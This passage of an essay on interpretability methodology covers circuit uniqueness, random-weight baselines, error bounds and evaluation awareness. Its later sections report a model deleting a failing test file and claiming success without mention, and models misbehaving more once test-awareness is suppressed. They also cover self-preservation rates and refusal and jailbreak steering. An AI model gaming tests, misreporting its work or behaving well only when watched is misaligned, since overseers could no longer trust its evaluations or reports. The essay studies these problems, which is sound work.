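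This requirement rules out at least some of the trivial alignments. In one of the Pythia experiments, the test sentences contained none of the names used to train the map. The flexible map did badly on these sentences, although it had been perfect on familiar names. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than how the model handles names in general.

Explanations can also pass such a test. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find the variables that matter in language models. Knowing these variables helped predict how the models would behave on changed versions of a task, including versions where other prediction methods could fail. For example, a model that can determine whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers may or may not be able to do the same in Turkish lira. If it represents the new price the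 same way as the old ones, the rest of the algorithm should work as before.

An explanation has to be tested on whether it predicts the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to a thousand sums. The rules of addition would predict the right answer to a new sum, but the network would probably get it wrong, so the rules would be a bad explanation of this network.

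Testing on new inputs can separate two explanations only if they predict different outputs for those inputs. The circuits {A} and {B} give the same output on every input the two-pathway network can receive, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. Researchers who want to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations also can't test an explanation in those situations beforehand, so they have to assume that its success on the new inputs they tried will continue.

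The effect of an intervention can also carry over to new inputs while the obvious explanation of it is wrong. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing random units made almost no difference. Zeroing the same 12 units reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions.

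These units seem to be a background condition that the answer depends on, like the heartbeat of someone doing a word puzzle, although it would be natural to conclude that they store facts about capitals. When Yavuz replaced the units' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they can't have determined which capital the model chose.

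### Is a useful explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If two explanations both predict what a network does and both help people control it, perhaps it doesn't matter that they give conflicting accounts of the steps. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world using different quantities but make the same predictions.

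An explanation can be useful for one purpose and fail at another. In the two-pathway network, the circuit {A} predicts every ordinary output. But someone who relied on it to switch the behaviour off by setting A to 0 would find that the output still equalled the input. The same mistake could leave a dangerous ability in place in a language model. Researchers who want to remove an ability need to know *every* pathway that supports it, which is much closer to what they wanted from a unique explanation.

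*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit when the evidence can't choose between them. This is easy for the two-pathway network without interventions, where either unit is enough and the network may use both. An honest report on the XOR network would have to cover tens of thousands of readings, and it wouldn't help anyone understand the network unless the readings had something in common.

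### Are circuits in language models unique?

Toy networks can't tell us how often real language models allow rival explanations. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rivals in GPT-2, using the task about Mary and John. They required each circuit to do the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for using the same connections again. They report two circuits, each of which gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name every time:

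| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of GPT-2 without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appear in either. As the researchers found more circuits, up to 20, the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with just three connections. None of the three was essential, because for each one, the search could find other good circuits without that connection.

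Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several separate mechanisms for the task. They argue that these mechanisms, unlike backups, are part of how the model normally works. Their results show clearly that a search of this kind doesn't lead to a single circuit, but less clearly that GPT-2 normally uses all the circuits the search finds.

The last row of the table is a reason for doubt. In the two-pathway network, either unit can still do the task after the other is removed. If GPT-2's circuits were similarly independent, removing circuit 1 should barely reduce accuracy, because 1,193 of circuit 2's connections would remain. Instead, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or circuit 2 may work only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the second case, the search has found a way to make GPT-2 do the task, but GPT-2 may normally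 do it differently.

The search also had about 32,500 connections to choose from, and the accuracy score depends only on which of two names is more likely. Three connections seem too few to find the names in a sentence, detect which one appears twice and suppress it, so their success suggests that a set of connections can achieve the score without carrying out this algorithm.

Yavuz looked at much smaller groups of units and tested every subset of them. The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the intermediate step more likely than the correct answer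 in 28 of 32 cases, and never did so when the units were chosen at random.

Changing the answer rarely required the full group of units. For the question about The Lion King, the smallest subset that worked had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer.

Simple arithmetic could account for much of this apparently strong evidence against unique circuits. Suppose each of the 12 units reduces the correct answer's lead by 1 point. If the lead is 3.5, any four units are enough to change the answer, so three separate groups can do it. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven units, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Yavuz found that the units' effects did mostly add up. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher, though Yavuz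 chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

On this interpretation, the separate subsets needn't carry out different algorithms. They may all push in the same direction, and any large enough push changes the answer. A single mechanism would then look like several in an experiment that only measures whether the answer changed.

The groups were fairly specific to their questions. They had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased a question, but on other questions they typically removed only 9–18% of the correct answer's lead. However, copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the lead, so part of the original effect came from disruption, not from information about Simba. The experiments covered at most 11 questions per model, and a different choice of 12 units might have given different results.

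### Matching networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm even if they can't tell which algorithm it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test based on the idea that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

The test starts from a circuit in each network. Researchers alter parts of a network outside its circuit, which should produce a variant that works in the same way. They then check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of the original or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear function can translate one set of activations into the other. They do this n times for each network. If s is the number of times, out of 2n, that a variant is closer to its own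 original, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the variants are always closer to their own originals, s is 2n and the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, because the similarities don't distinguish the two networks.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and made 100 variants of each. Four of the solutions sort the list, and the other two count to find duplicates. Networks with the same solution scored high. Comparisons among the four sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

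Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The scores mostly agreed with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

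If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. For example, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights matched on this task. But a wrong explanation of the small model would carry over as easily as a right one. The method also uses a linear similarity measure, so it shares the assumption behind linear alignment maps.

The method also depends on knowing which parts of a network it can safely alter. Chen and colleagues found many circuits for this task in GPT-2, and a connection outside one of them may be inside another. Sun and Toneva used circuits that earlier researchers had published. Repeating the comparison with several circuits for the same model would show how much the score depends on the choice of circuit.

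## What evidence does each claim about a network need?

A claim about a network can be true even when several explanations fit the evidence. For example, researchers can show that a language model's activations reveal when it is about to refuse a request, without knowing which circuit produces the refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show that stronger claims need stronger evidence. They sort claims by three levels of causal question: what we observe, what happens when we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

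### Three claims about refusal

Developers train most language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Suppose researchers suspect that one layer of a model is involved in refusal. They could do three experiments:

| Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to predict refusal from the layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
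| Replace the layer's activations and compare how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the change works on new jailbreaks |
| Take one prompt that jailbroke the model and find a change in activations that makes it refuse | This change would have produced a refusal on this prompt | Whether it would do so on any other prompt |

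The probe might succeed only because of a common cause. For example, an earlier layer might encode that a request mentions explosives, which leaves a trace in this layer but leads to refusal by a route that bypasses it. Replacing the layer's activations tests for this, but the average effect can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 jailbreaks before the change and 60 after it. The change might have only turned 40 answers into refusals, or it might have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 original refusals into answers.

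Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without additional, controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A network is its own structural causal model, so researchers can rerun each of the 100 prompts with the change and see which answers differ. If the model picks its words partly by chance, they also need to reuse the same random draws. Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", are difficult to verify because researchers must know which activations stand for recognising harm, and rival alignments may give different answers.

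A reliable way of causing refusals may not reveal how the model normally refuses. Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector v, scaled by α, to its activations, and find that it refuses more often as α grows. This shows that v gives them some control over refusal, but v might represent general caution, or several things at once. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that v works on other kinds of prompt, doesn't change unrelated behaviour and combines predictably with other interventions.

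Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, such as the claim that a layer "encodes" something because a probe can read it. They accept that some of these verbs may just be conventions in the field, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

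### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they used the result to argue for a statistical correction that many researchers left out. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If one test in a thousand gives a false positive, we should expect about 130 false positives from a brain with no activity. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, a reanalysis with a correction found no active regions in the salmon.

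A neural network also has a great many parts to test, and some methods find apparently meaningful structure even in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes a comparison:

1. Analyse the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

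p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

A small p means random weights would rarely score as well as the trained network. If none of 100 copies with random weights matches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing would, but they were not significantly better than probes of the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better than probes of the random copies only in BERT's middle layers.

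The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained model's representations of individual words but had random layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly more than chance. So the model builds up some information about location, but much of the information the probe uses was already in the word representations.

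The comparison measures how much training added, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information. Much of the information about parts of speech, for example, comes with the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. Researchers must also choose what to randomise. Randomising all the weights tests the effect of all the training, while randomising the upper layers tests only what those layers contribute.

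This comparison with random networks would expose the flexible alignment maps that fitted random language models perfectly. But it is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges, because it rules out only one kind of alternative. In the small network with two pathways, the circuits {A} and {B} have the same score, so the comparison could not help us choose between them.

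### Error bounds that survive checking

Asiaee uses a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity to calculate margins of error that stay valid while researchers keep checking their results. Ordinary margins are too narrow for repeated checking, because each look at the data is another chance to be misled by luck.

The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. If the number of runs n is fixed in advance, the true average score lies within

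√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed average with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs and a 5% risk of error, the margin is 0.043. To allow for a look after every run, we can divide the 5% among all the possible stopping points, giving the nth look a share of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ however long the experiment continues. The price is a wider margin, which at 1,000 runs is now 0.095.

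Asiaee gets narrower margins from a method based on betting. To test whether the true average could be some value m, we start with $1 and bet on each result at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the chance that we *ever* reach $20 is at most 5%, so if we reach it, we can rule m out. The margin shrinks quickly when the scores vary little. After 2,000 runs on the task about Mary and John, it was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the first method. The 13-head circuit needed about 100 runs to pass the 0.9 mark and would have needed 1,875 with the first method.

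The method also lets researchers test more often where they suspect the claim fails. If a kind of intervention makes up 1% of those the claim covers but 10% of the runs, each of its results gets a tenth of the usual weight. If researchers test ten circuits and report the best one, they can divide the 5% risk by ten, allowing 0.5% for each circuit.

These intervals make the answer precise, but only for the question the researcher chose. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a network and its simplified version agreed on 67% of final answers, while a score based on their output probabilities was 58%, and the two intervals did not overlap. Asiaee also says that the method doesn't show whether an explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

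### Would another analyst reach the same conclusion?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether circuits could supply this documentation, given that two competent analysts might make different choices when searching for them.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John, varying seven choices, including how to ablate components, how to score a circuit and how to decide its size. Every option came from published work. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components.

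The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. For instance, if six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late ones, 24 of the 45 possible pairs differ, so the flip rate is 53%.

Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that the program could describe. The flip rate among these was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, pointed to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, pointed to late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it, and even the most lenient version of this rule requires 80%.

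Agreeing on one choice in advance helped less than one might hope:

| What the analysts agree on | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 73.1% |
| How to ablate components | 70.1% |
| How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| The circuit's size, which the statement also leaves out | 27.1% |

The last row concerns only where in the model the behaviour is located, yet more than a quarter of pairs disagree. Random circuits of the same sizes disagree more often, in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches do find something about GPT-2.

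The 73.2% depends heavily on which analyses are included. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit under Mahale's rules, and one of the four ways of scoring accounts for 52% of those that did. Every published option also counts equally toward the figure, although some may be worse than others. "Early layers" and "late layers" may not contradict each other, because the task takes several steps and two circuits could capture different steps.

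But the circuits differed too much to be descriptions of the same thing. Two circuits typically shared only 4% of their connections. They were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, barely more than expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale tested one model on one task, so nobody knows whether larger models would give more stable results.

### Does good behaviour depend on being tested?

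Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves in invented situations, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the model's behaviour in tests could then no longer predict its behaviour in real use. But this doesn't always happen, because tasks that make a model suspect a test will also do so if they come up in real use.

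Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to measure the problem. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences, and looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated conversations, and in most of these the model wrote nothing about a test. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions showed such signs. These figures are uncertain because a probe built for the same purpose agreed only weakly with the translations.

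All of this is observation. To find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, Anthropic intervened on an earlier version of the model. It wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except for one theme, and subtracted the activations on one from those on the other to get a vector. It made three such vectors:

- An agent recognises that it is being tested, or does not.
- Someone is monitoring the outputs, or nobody is.
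- An agent behaves differently when observed, or does not.

Anthropic then suppressed each vector throughout the model, about as strongly as it could without making the outputs strange. As a control, it did the same with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing the three vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. There were smaller increases in following harmful instructions from the company deploying the model and in deceiving users, though no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Suppression had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did without suppression.

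The experiment supports the claim that suppressing these vectors makes some kinds of misbehaviour more common in these tests. It is weaker evidence that the model behaves well *because* it suspects a test. The vectors might also carry a more general suspicion, including that a user means harm. Suppressing them would then make the model more helpful to malicious users whatever it believed about being tested, which would fit the finding that misuse increased most. In that case the intervention is fat-handed. The control vectors about trains can't rule this out, because they show only that disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't have the same effect. A better control would be a vector for suspicion of users that is unrelated to testing.

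Similar experiments on other models have had different results. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua writes that suppressing awareness of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes increased its misaligned responses. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppression left self-preservation almost unchanged in the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. The model mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its responses before the intervention, so there may have been little to suppress. Strengthening the awareness lowered the rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%.

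A model's behaviour in a test may also depend on what it believes the test is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. "The effect of being tested" may therefore be as poorly defined as "the effect of obesity", because a model can hold different beliefs about being tested, and these affect its behaviour differently.

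More recent figures on test awareness don't settle how much it matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on the later model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of test conversations, an AI judge concluded that the model's internal states showed awareness of a test and connected it to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair because "connected to a choice" is a causal claim, and a judge that reads descriptions of activations has only observed them.

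### Does the answer follow from the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model acted as it did. This works only if the reasoning affects the answer and leaves out nothing important.

A case in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview casts doubt on the second condition. The model's task was to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, on the grounds that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but at about 10% of the words and word fragments, the translated activations referred to a grader, including a reference to being "penalized for deleting tests". Anthropic did not test whether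 these activations affected what the model did.

Researchers can test the first condition by altering the model's written reasoning and letting it continue from the altered version. Suppose a model is working out the cost of three tickets at $12 each plus a $5 fee, and writes that the tickets cost $36. If researchers change this to $38 and the model answers $43 instead of $41, its answer depended on that step. As a control, they can reword the step without changing the number, which should leave the answer at $41.

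If the answer stays at $41 after we change the number, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have computed the answer before it wrote anything, without using the written reasoning. But it may also have corrected the mistake, or repeated the sum as a backup. Researchers can try to distinguish these possibilities by looking for a correction in the text, or by cutting the reasoning off early and asking for an immediate answer.

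A changed answer doesn't show that the reasoning is complete, either. If we had altered the sentence about removing and modifying files, Claude Mythos Preview might have left the file alone, and we could have concluded that this sentence explained the deletion. But thoughts about a grader could still have influenced both the sentence and the deletion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies as evidence that written reasoning is typically unfaithful to the model's computation. It also points out that many plausible stories can justify the same behaviour afterwards.

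### Is usefulness enough?

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would help with a larger goal, and judge a method by how well it does on that task. On this view, researchers don't need to show that they have found the network's true mechanism. The approach responds to a real failing. Methods can score well on internal measures, such as how accurately they reconstruct activations, without revealing much about what the network has learned. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge some practical successes, including concepts extracted from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve.

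Joshi and colleagues respond to the pragmatic view by arguing that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the larger goal, and that there must be a reason to expect it will. Probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the kind of input changed, and edits to a model's knowledge have stopped working when someone rephrased the question. In each case, the method relied on something that held for the original examples but not in general. They conclude that a good proxy must rule out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is sympathetic to the pragmatic view, adds that a test of usefulness needs a comparison with random networks and a margin of error.

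A pragmatist could reply that success in varied tests is itself a reason to expect success elsewhere. Doctors have good reason to give new patients paracetamol because it has worked for so many others, although researchers still disagree about its mechanism. Joshi and colleagues' view is partly compatible with this reply, because they hold that different uses need different amounts of knowledge. Sorting a model's outputs into two classes may only require finding activations in which the classes are separable. Steering a model requires finding the group of directions that a concept occupies, and editing a single fact requires separating it from everything else.

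The reply is weaker when researchers can't test a method in the situation they care about. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the pragmatic proposal, discusses the proposal's example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of cases in one evaluation, and in 8% after researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested. This result was useful whatever the vector stands for, because it gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the 0%. But 8% is a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in similar real situations only if subtracting the vector puts the model in the state it would be in there.
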